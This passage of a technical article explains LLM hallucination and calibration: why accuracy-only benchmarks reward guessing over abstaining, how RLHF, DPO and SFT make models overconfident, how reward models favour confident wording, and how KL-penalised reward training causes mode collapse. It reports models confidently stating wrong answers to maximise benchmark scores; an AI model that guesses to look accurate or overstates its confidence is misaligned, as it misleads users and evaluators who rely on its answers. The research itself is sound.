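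These results are weaker evidence for the theory than they may seem. The Good–Turing estimate works when the training data are a random sample from the source of interest, but here the researchers chose the examples to produce each once-seen rate, so the rate does not estimate how many materials remained to be found. A model may simply generalize better after training on many systems of elements once each than after training on a few systems repeatedly. Discoveries still rose in a further experiment that held the number of different systems fixed, so variety, measured by that number, is not the whole explanation. The experiment does not rule out other effects of repetition.

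### Uncertain inside, silent outside

Both bounds concern a model whose output follows the distribution of its training text, so they do not imply that AI systems must hallucinate. Suppose again that 20% of questions concern people whose birthdays were absent from training, and that the model has memorized all the others. If it samples its answers, it is wrong about 20% of the time. If a program instead reads the model's probabilities and replies "I don't know" unless some date has a probability above 50%, the system answers the other 80% of questions correctly and makes no errors.

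The theorem still holds for this system. If the training text almost always states a date, a system that says "I don't know" to 20% of questions does not match the text, so $\delta$ is about 0.2 and the lower bound falls to zero. But the model's own probabilities have not changed, and 1/365 is still the right probability for each unseen birthday. Kalai and colleagues write in *Nature* that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", but this is true only if calibration means matching the training text. A system can stop hallucinating and still have accurate confidence in its answers.

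The preprint illustrates the point with a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". The *Nature* version omits this example, but Kalai and colleagues also say in a summary of the preprint that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

Calibration makes these errors easier to catch. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, two samples will agree only once in 365 tries on average, so a program can ask the model twice and abstain when the answers differ. The preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. Lowering the temperature would make the answers agree more often without making them more likely to be right.

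The bound for once-seen facts also barely applies to facts that appear often or follow rules. Almost no national capital appears only once in the training data, and models seldom get capitals wrong. References to books and articles also usually appear in several places, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a network has to store titles alongside everything else it learns.

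The more general inequality does cover such failures, because a poor model also does badly on the validity test. For example, a model that uses only the previous two words to predict the next cannot determine whether "completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind". If the two are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Fixing errors like these requires a better model, since abstaining more often would only hide them.

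### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants often guess instead of abstaining because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten prominent benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might score it lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

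Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They first asked the questions as usual, then added an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Instruction to guess | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
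| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini despite making almost four times as many errors. If scoring deducted one point for each error, o4-mini would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini guesses too and beats o4-mini even on accuracy.

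Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. If the rule is that an error loses three points, for example, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Penalties for errors are an old idea, but a model that doesn't know the penalty cannot adapt to it. They want popular existing benchmarks to adopt such rubrics, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

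They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the method of asking twice and abstaining when the answers conflict. With no rubric, the method lowered the accuracy of all four models, and GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%. With a stated penalty of one point, it raised all four scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The method also appeared to help when the stated penalty was zero, but for that test the researchers had changed it to pick the better of two answers and never abstain, so the result doesn't show that abstaining doesn't lower scores under an open rubric.

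Stating the penalty was not enough to make the models cautious. When the penalty was three or nine points per error, all four scored below zero without the extra check, so they would have done better by never answering. An open rubric can reveal this overconfidence, but a model can follow the rule only if it can estimate well whether it is right. Developers could try to teach this by putting similar penalties into the training reward.

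Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model could learn to be careful on tests with rubrics and still guess in ordinary conversation. Sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining also provides no category for a useful hedge, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday. But grading confidence separately can give a perfect calibration score to a model that is always wrong, as long as it always reports 0% confidence.

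Their explanation of the cause is also less certain than the arithmetic. They show that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but not how much current hallucination results from developers pursuing accuracy. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the questions although the usual score gave it no credit for this, which suggests that developers already respond to other incentives.

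## What do RLHF and other post-training do to calibration?

Most people use post-trained assistants, whose probabilities are usually less reliable than those of base models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes an early comparison. On a subset of MMLU, it plots the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the options A to D against how often those options were correct. The ECE rose from 0.007 for the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF).

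These figures cover all four options, so the reported error can be half the gap for the chosen letter, as in the earlier MMLU example. If GPT-4 underrated the other three letters equally, an ECE of 0.074 means it was about 15 percentage points too confident in its answers.

The two plots compare only the start and end of post-training, so they cannot show which part of it caused the change. They also cannot show whether post-training rescaled the probabilities or removed information from them. If it had only stretched every probability towards 0 or 1, a higher temperature could undo the change. Lower accuracy is an unlikely cause, since the base and post-trained models did equally well on average across OpenAI's multiple-choice exams.

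One set of questions is also a narrow basis for judging a model. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Later OpenAI models give many answers the maximum confidence. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that on MMLU, GPT-4o Mini had a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of questions and GPT-4o on 22.7%. A correction that uses only the confidence can lower these scores to a more realistic value, but it has to lower them all to the same value.

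### Five models before and after

*The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026) compares five open base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and works. Each arrow in the table points from the base model to the post-trained one. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | ECE | Errors at 95% confidence or above | Share of answers at that confidence that were wrong |
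|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

The post-trained models made 10 to 35 times as many near-certain errors as the base models, partly because they gave far more near-certain answers overall. The share of near-certain answers that were wrong also grew, by a factor of three to ten. In the base models, that share was 3 to 4%, about what a calibrated model would show.

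Confidence here is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a greedily decoded answer, so it is not the model's probability for the whole answer or for its meaning.

The exact multiples are also uncertain. In the main results, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points after post-training, which would raise the ECE of an overconfident model even if its confidence stayed the same. But the paper's breakdown by dataset shows accuracy rising and gives different error counts. Both sets of results show a large increase in ECE and in near-certain errors. Faulty marking can't explain the increase, since two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed 98.6% of them as factual mistakes.

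### The chat format

Assistants normally receive text in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Base models don't, so comparing the two can confuse the effects of training and layout. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated these effects on MMLU by also running the post-trained versions of their six models without the template. Average ECE over the answer letters was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models with the plain prompt, and 0.220 with the template. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with post-training and by another 1.1 with the template.

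When asked about their confidence instead, every post-trained model was worse calibrated than its base version, whether it chose between "true" and "false", wrote a percentage or picked a phrase. The largest change was in Gemma 3 4B, whose ECE on the true-or-false question rose from 0.021 to 0.655 with the template.

*The Alignment Paradox* ran a similar control on three models and counted errors at 95% confidence or above:

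| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Without the template, the post-trained models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many near-certain errors as the base models, and the paper concludes that the changed weights account for most of the problem. The counts support this conclusion less well than the ratios do, because removing the template eliminated 529 of Llama 3 8B's 619 extra errors and about half of Mistral 7B's. The comparison is also confounded, because the base models' prompt included two solved examples and the post-trained models' plain prompt had none.

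The template seems to matter more here than on MMLU, perhaps partly because it can't change the length or wording of an answer chosen from MMLU's lettered options. The template is not really separate from training, since the model learned how to respond to it during post-training.

### Confidence in its own answers

The template also marks whether the user or the assistant wrote an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models each MMLU option either in the user's message or as the assistant's previous reply, then asked how likely the option was to be correct. Averaged over the six models, confidence was higher when the option appeared as the assistant's reply, by 16 points on the true-or-false question, 18 points in written percentages and 27 points in phrases. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

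Because the options exclude each other, a model's confidence levels for the four should add up to 100%. The average totals were between 135% and 243% when the options came from the user, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 198% and 315% when they came from the assistant.

The effect depends on the label, because the researchers placed all four options in the assistant's reply in turn, including ones the model would not have chosen. This differs from a model trusting an answer more because it actually gave that answer, which might be reasonable. The prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other), which may have contributed to the effect.

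The result is the opposite of what sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would produce, since a mainly sycophantic model would be more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list sycophancy as another way RLHF can distort confidence. The two effects may still coexist, because these prompts did not say that the user believed the answer.

### Following one model through training

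Tülu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* tested the version built on Llama 3.1 8B. Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so answer length doesn't confound the comparison between stages.

| Stage | Near-certain errors | Near-certain answers that were wrong | Entropy of the first token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
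| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Every stage made the model more confident. The fall in first-token entropy is harder to interpret than the errors. A base model may be unsure whether to begin with "The", "It" or a name. Once it has learned the expected style, it is more certain of its first token, even if it is no more certain of the fact.

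Answer length makes the results for a Mistral 7B series harder to interpret. The SFT model made only 13 near-certain errors, compared with 186 for the base model and 655 after DPO. But the SFT model answered in sentences of about 10 to 12 tokens, in which ordinary words with several alternatives lower the average probability. At a threshold of 80%, it made more confident errors than the base model (1,473 versus 1,341).

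### Why rewards make models overconfident

Suppose that, given everything a model can work out, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%. The model gives A with probability $q$ and earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Its expected reward is

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

The reward is highest at $q=1$, whereas log loss would have put $q$ at 0.6. As in the earlier example, the reward is absolute error with the sign reversed, and absolute error is not a proper loss. At $q=0.6$, the model would answer correctly only 52% of the time, while always choosing A would be correct 60% of the time. Training on reward therefore improves single answers by removing the variation that made the probabilities accurate.

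A KL penalty keeps $q$ below 1. But the value of $q$ depends on the strength of the penalty and on the reference model, so it would match the true chance only by coincidence.

Preference training without a reward model has a related problem. Let $y_w$ be the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. DPO works with the gap

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

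Its loss is $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference model. The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is negative for every finite gap, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, though by less and less.

This loss is a proper log loss for predicting which answer a person preferred. If annotators judged the same pair many times and chose $y_w$ in 60% of cases, the loss would be lowest at a finite gap, $\beta\Delta=\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. With one label per pair, the gap can keep growing on repeated passes, much as the old image classifiers became more confident on images they had already learned. Even if the predicted preferences were calibrated, they would not measure how likely an answer is to be true.

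*The Alignment Paradox* states a theorem that DPO drives the leading token's probability towards 100% on facts the model doesn't know. The loss alone does not imply this, because the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers can also grow without limit if the rejected answer's probability falls towards zero while the preferred answer's stays at, say, 30%.

### Putting a ceiling on the gap

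The paper's remedy is to replace $\beta\Delta$ in the loss with the smaller of $\beta\Delta$ and a ceiling:

$$M_{\max}=3.8\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\ln|V|}\right)$$

Here $H_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's entropy for the first token of the answer, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The ceiling is 3.8 when the reference model is certain and falls to about 1.4 when that model is as uncertain as possible. Once a pair reaches its ceiling, the loss is flat, so the pair no longer changes the model.

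The researchers further trained the post-trained Mistral 7B on 3,000 preference pairs. After one pass, the bounded version made 1,591 near-certain errors, 2% fewer than the 1,630 with standard DPO. After eight passes, it made 1,559, 35% fewer than the 2,409 with standard DPO. Accuracy stayed at 47.6% with the bounded version but dropped to 43.8% with standard DPO.

The ceiling thus mainly limits the harm from unusually long preference training and doesn't restore the base model's calibration. The starting checkpoint already made 1,615 near-certain errors. Between the first and tenth passes, ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363 with the ceiling, compared with 0.282 to 0.410 with standard DPO.

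### Reward models prefer confident wording

RLHF can also teach a model to sound sure. In RLHF, a reward model scores each answer in place of a human judge. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether these scores depend on stated confidence. They took two copies of each answer and added a random confidence from 0 to 3 to one and from 7 to 10 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer.

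The data used to train reward models rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the models have little chance to learn to penalize high confidence in bad answers. Leng and colleagues also compared two models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO. On commonsense questions, the SFT versions stated a range of confidences, while the preference-trained versions mostly chose values near the top of the scale.

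That comparison doesn't prove that the reward model caused the change. Stronger evidence comes from their attempts to correct the reward, after which PPO produced better-calibrated statements than with the original reward. This finding concerns verbalized confidence, however. Token probabilities can become overconfident even if the reward is perfectly accurate, as the 60% example shows.

### Why SFT gives mixed results

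SFT largely preserved calibration in Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral comparison, as one might expect because it uses the same log loss as pretraining. In the Tülu 3 series, however, SFT quadrupled near-certain errors.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that SFT can repair calibration after reinforcement learning has damaged it. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, separately with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data. The SFT model had an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. GRPO raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but its AUROC was only 0.809. DPO gave a similar result to GRPO.

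*The Alignment Paradox* suggests that SFT increases confidence because each training example rewards only one continuation. That can't be the whole explanation, because each pretraining example also rewards only one continuation, yet log loss is still lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

A better explanation is that log loss calibrates a model to its training examples, which can differ from the test questions. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the training examples covered all seven test benchmarks and included versions of the tasks in which the model evaluated itself, so predicting the examples well was almost the same as having accurate confidence on the test. The Tülu 3 examples were a broad mixture of 940,000 conversations and tasks, while the test was about obscure facts.

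Training on examples written by another model can be especially harmful to calibration. Suppose a teacher model always gives the same answer to a given question and is right on 80% of questions. A student that learns to predict the teacher perfectly will be almost 100% confident but only 80% accurate, even though its log loss on the teacher's text is very low. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues that identified synthetic data as one of the main causes of miscalibration after instruction tuning. Repeated passes over a small set of examples can also harm calibration, for the same reason as in any other training.

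Whether higher confidence harms calibration also depends on whether the model was underconfident to begin with. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that fine-tuning had no consistent effect on the calibration of models that handle both images and text. On one test, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model's average confidence rose from 37% to 83% and its accuracy from 58% to 74%. The model went from underconfident to overconfident, but its ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.096.

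### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Training can affect a model's token probabilities differently at different points in a long chain of reasoning. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same set of mathematics problems in three ways. SFT used correct solutions from a larger model. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. In on-policy distillation, the model generated its own solutions and was trained to match the larger model's token probabilities at each step.

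The study measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. Because this measure is not a percentage, it can't be used to report ECE, so the study tests whether higher confidence goes with better results.

| Further training | AUROC of confidence before reasoning | Accuracy, vote over all solutions | Accuracy, vote over the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
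| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the reinforcement-learning model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail to solve. After reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of all for choosing between solutions. Li and colleagues suggest that rewarding the final answer does little to make the early probabilities reflect difficulty, but that confidence separates correct from incorrect attempts once the model has committed to an approach.

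SFT was most useful during reasoning. Stopping unpromising attempts early raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 18.8% to 26.9% while using only 30% of the tokens. After distillation, confidence was informative at first but became misleading late in a solution, when it was higher for incorrect attempts than for correct ones.

These results show that reinforcement learning can improve how well a model's confidence ranks its finished solutions, even though the training gives no incentive for the probabilities to match how often those solutions are right. The results cover one model that had already been instruction-tuned, so they don't show what happens to a base model.

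### When a probability is no longer a forecast

A model trained on reward may give answer B a probability of 99% because B is the best choice, although B has only a 60% chance of being right. The 99% is still an accurate probability that the model will write B. The model is in much the same position as a student who has to pick one answer in an exam and circles B as a best guess, without claiming to be certain.

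This does no harm to someone who wants a single answer and can check it, such as a programmer with good tests. It matters when a program uses the probability to decide whether to accept an answer. At a 95% threshold, the Qwen3 8B base model in *The Alignment Paradox* would have answered 1,935 questions and made 50 errors, while the post-trained version would have answered 6,908 and made 1,768.

Drawing more samples may not reveal such errors. When the researchers drew ten samples at a temperature of 0.7, the post-trained models repeated the same wrong answer every time for 68.4% of their near-certain errors. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51, almost chance, in post-trained ones. Müller and colleagues, however, found agreement between samples useful in post-trained models. They studied long solutions to science and mathematics problems, where mistakes have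 more chances to diverge than in a three-token answer about an obscure person.

Even among answers above 95% confidence, the average token probability still carries some information about correctness. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral 7B and 0.72 for Qwen3 8B, while agreement between samples reached only 0.54 and 0.52. Rejecting the least confident fifth of Qwen3 8B's answers in this range raised accuracy modestly, from 73.8% to 79.3%.

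The network's internal activity is more informative than its output probabilities. A simple classifier trained on a late layer of Mistral 7B could tell confident correct answers from confident errors with an AUROC of 0.81 before DPO and 0.80 after ten passes of it. Much of the information that could identify the model's errors remained in the network, even though its output probabilities had become less reliable.

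## Why does training on rewards concentrate probability on a few outputs?

Suppose a model can give three outputs, which earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. If it gives them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its average reward is 0.93. As in the earlier example of answers with a 60% and a 40% chance of being right, the average is highest when the best output has all the probability. In general, if the model gives output $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and the output earns $R(y)$, the expected reward is

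$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]=\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)$$

If several outputs tie for the best, giving everything to one of them scores as well as any other division.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) stress that a model would score highest by repeating the single text with the highest reward, even if it had tried every possible text and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Poor exploration and faulty rewards are therefore not the cause of this concentration.

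### The target of a KL penalty

RLHF usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a strength of $\beta$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

To find the best $\pi$, write both terms as one sum:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, gives a proper distribution:

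$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta\ln Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the target distribution, and maximizing the penalized reward is the same as matching it. If the reference model gives the three outputs probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the targets are as follows:

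| | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Target at β = 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Target at β = 0.01 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | about 10⁻⁹ |

The ratio between any two outputs shows why the target changes so fast:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}$$

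A difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the ratio by 1.1 at β = 1, by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 22,000 at β = 0.01. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that the factor is above 10⁴³ at β = 0.001, a value it describes as common. In the example, raising the average reward from 0.93 to 1.0 removes nearly all the variety in the model's outputs.

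### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the target gives a nonzero probability to every output the reference model can produce, and concludes that a model trained with the penalty cannot collapse onto one output or a few. The proof is correct, but it does not rule out mode collapse in the usual sense, where nearly all samples are alike. In the last row of the table, the second output has a nonzero probability but would turn up about once in 37,000 samples, so a user who drew a few hundred would almost certainly see only one output.

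Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. The penalty does this when β is large compared with the differences in reward. β has to be judged against the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the target as dividing β by ten.

The β needed to reach a given accuracy also depends on the starting model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates it for RLVR, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. For a target that is correct 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.46 if it is right half the time. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the target accuracy and calculate β from it.

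### Reading the target as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for the target has the form of Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues treat $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as a prior and $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence, so reward training updates the reference model on the assumption that its outputs are good. On this reading, a developer first decides which distribution the model should have and then chooses a way to approximate it, such as reward training or the Monte Carlo samplers described earlier.

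The result has the form of a posterior, but it is calibrated only if the reference model is a calibrated prior and $R(y)/\beta$ equals the log-likelihood of some real evidence, up to a constant. If the reward is a log-likelihood, β has to be 1. Setting β to 0.1 would raise the likelihood to the tenth power, which counts the same evidence ten times.

In the review example, conditioning on one star raised the share of angry reviews from 5% to 56%. If the reward is the classifier's probability of one star instead of its logarithm, angry reviews get 10% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. A β of about 0.24 matches the 56% share but gives mixed reviews 15% instead of 35%, and no β gives all three kinds of review the correct shares.

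Training on correctness rewards can also count the same knowledge twice. Suppose again that answers A and B have a 60% and a 40% chance of being right. If the reference model already gives them those probabilities, their average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 add no information. Yet at β = 0.1, the target raises A's probability to 92%.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward that would lead to the true distribution $p$. In the notation used here, it is $R(y)=\beta\ln\big(p(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, which is positive for outputs whose probability is too low under the reference model and negative for those whose probability is too high. An output with a true probability of 40% and a reference probability of 20% would have a reward of $\beta\ln 2$. If the reference model already matched $p$, the reward would be zero for every output. A developer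 would have to know $p$ to calculate this reward, and there is no reason to expect scores from human preferences or answer checkers to take this form.

### Forward and reverse KL

Many researchers attribute mode collapse to the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Pretraining uses the forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ is the target and $q$ is the model. The reverse divergence is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$. Textbooks call the forward version mass-covering and the reverse version mode-seeking.

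The earlier program picks each word of "New York" or "Los Angeles" independently. The forward divergence is lowest when the program draws each word at its true frequency, so that it covers both cities but sometimes writes "New Angeles". The reverse divergence is then infinite, because "New Angeles" has zero probability under the target. The reverse divergence is lowest when the program always writes the same city.

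In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this account to GRPO, the RLVR algorithm. They treat GRPO as minimizing a reverse divergence to a target proportional to $e^{R(y)/\alpha}$, in the limit where $\alpha$ goes to zero. But they acknowledge that in this limit the target itself puts all its probability on the best output. A forward divergence to the same target would therefore have the same minimum.

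GX-Chen and colleagues make this objection more generally, arguing that mode-seeking and mass-covering describe what happens when a model cannot represent the target. A program that could make the second word depend on the first would match the target's probabilities for both cities exactly under either divergence. If a flexible model concentrates probability on one output, that may be because the target does too.

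Reversing the order inside the penalty doesn't solve this, because it produces a different target. With the penalty $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the best distribution is

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the three outputs in the example, this gives:

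| β | Target with reverse-KL penalty | Target with forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53, 0.29, 0.18 | 0.53, 0.29, 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.78, 0.17, 0.04 | 0.75, 0.18, 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.99997, 0.00003, 10⁻⁹ | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 |

The forward penalty also concentrates the target as β falls, but more slowly. At β = 0.01, the second output keeps 3% of the probability, about a thousand times its share under the usual penalty. This is partly consistent with the opposing view in *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026), which concludes that a well-chosen divergence is a powerful tool for keeping reasoning models diverse. Neither penalty guarantees variety, but the choice between them can greatly affect how much probability weaker outputs keep.

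The method that Li, Li and colleagues propose compares the answers sampled for each question and pushes the model's relative probabilities for them towards shares proportional to $e^{R/\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above zero. This isn't a forward-KL penalty either. On a set of hard optimization problems, its solutions had an average quality of 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO's. That gain may come as much from the less concentrated target as from the direction of the divergence, and the figures measure the quality of the solutions, not their variety.

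### When good answers earn the same reward

In RLVR, all correct answers usually earn the same reward, so the exponential factor in the ratio of their probabilities is 1. Under either penalty and at any β, the target keeps the same ratio as the reference model. If the reference model gives one correct solution 15 times the probability of another, the target does too.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a form of mode collapse, because they want every high-reward output to have a high probability. But the rare solution still becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the two correct solutions 3% and 0.2%, and wrong answers the rest. With a very small β, the target gives the correct solutions about 94% and 6%, because it discards the wrong answers and keeps the ratio between the correct ones. The rare solution is then about thirty times as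 likely as before. A user who draws 20 samples will probably see it at least once, whereas before training they probably wouldn't have.

When two outputs differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely in the target. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference probabilities of about 1.7% and 0.26%, respectively. The two outputs are equally likely only at β ≈ 0.13. At higher values of β, the output with the higher reference probability is more likely, and at lower values, the one with the higher reward is.

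Their remedy, called MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), changes the rewards so that all good outputs are equally likely in the target. It picks a threshold for a good output and, as an anchor $z$, the good output with the highest reference probability. Every good output then earns

$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

and the others keep their ordinary reward. If all three outputs in the running example count as good and β is 0.1, their rewards become 1.00, 1.05 and 1.09, and each has a target probability of one third. The extra reward exactly offsets the reference model's preference for the anchor.

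GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA on larger tasks. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on open-ended requests and scored its answers with a reward model not used in training. The score rose from 1.17 to 1.32 with GRPO, and to 1.45 or 1.60 with MARA, depending on the direction of the penalty. The number of functionally distinct answers fell slightly from 4.0 with GRPO and rose to 4.1 or 4.6 with MARA. But a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to about 0.19 under every method. In drug design, MARA found 4 to 12% more high-reward molecules than a strong existing method, though some of these differences were within the variation between runs.

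MARA's target is no more calibrated than the usual one, since it replaces the reference model's frequencies with equal probabilities. It also assigns these equal probabilities to strings rather than meanings, so a correct answer with a hundred acceptable wordings gets a hundred times the probability of a correct answer with only one.

### Drift during training

The simplest test of MARA also suggests that collapse has a cause besides the target. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model preferred. MARA kept many runs close to an even split. The ordinary target keeps the base model's ratio between the two answers, so unless the base model almost never wrote 2, most of the ordinary runs must have become much more concentrated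 than their target.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They study a simplified learner with one adjustable score per outcome, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Training changes the scores continuously in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The ratio of two outcomes then changes at the rate

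$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)-p_j\,(r_j-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the current average reward. Each push is multiplied by the outcome's own probability, so if two outcomes are equally good, the more common one grows faster.

Suppose A and B are both correct and start at 50% and 30%, and a wrong answer has the other 20%. Solving the equations gives these shares as accuracy improves:

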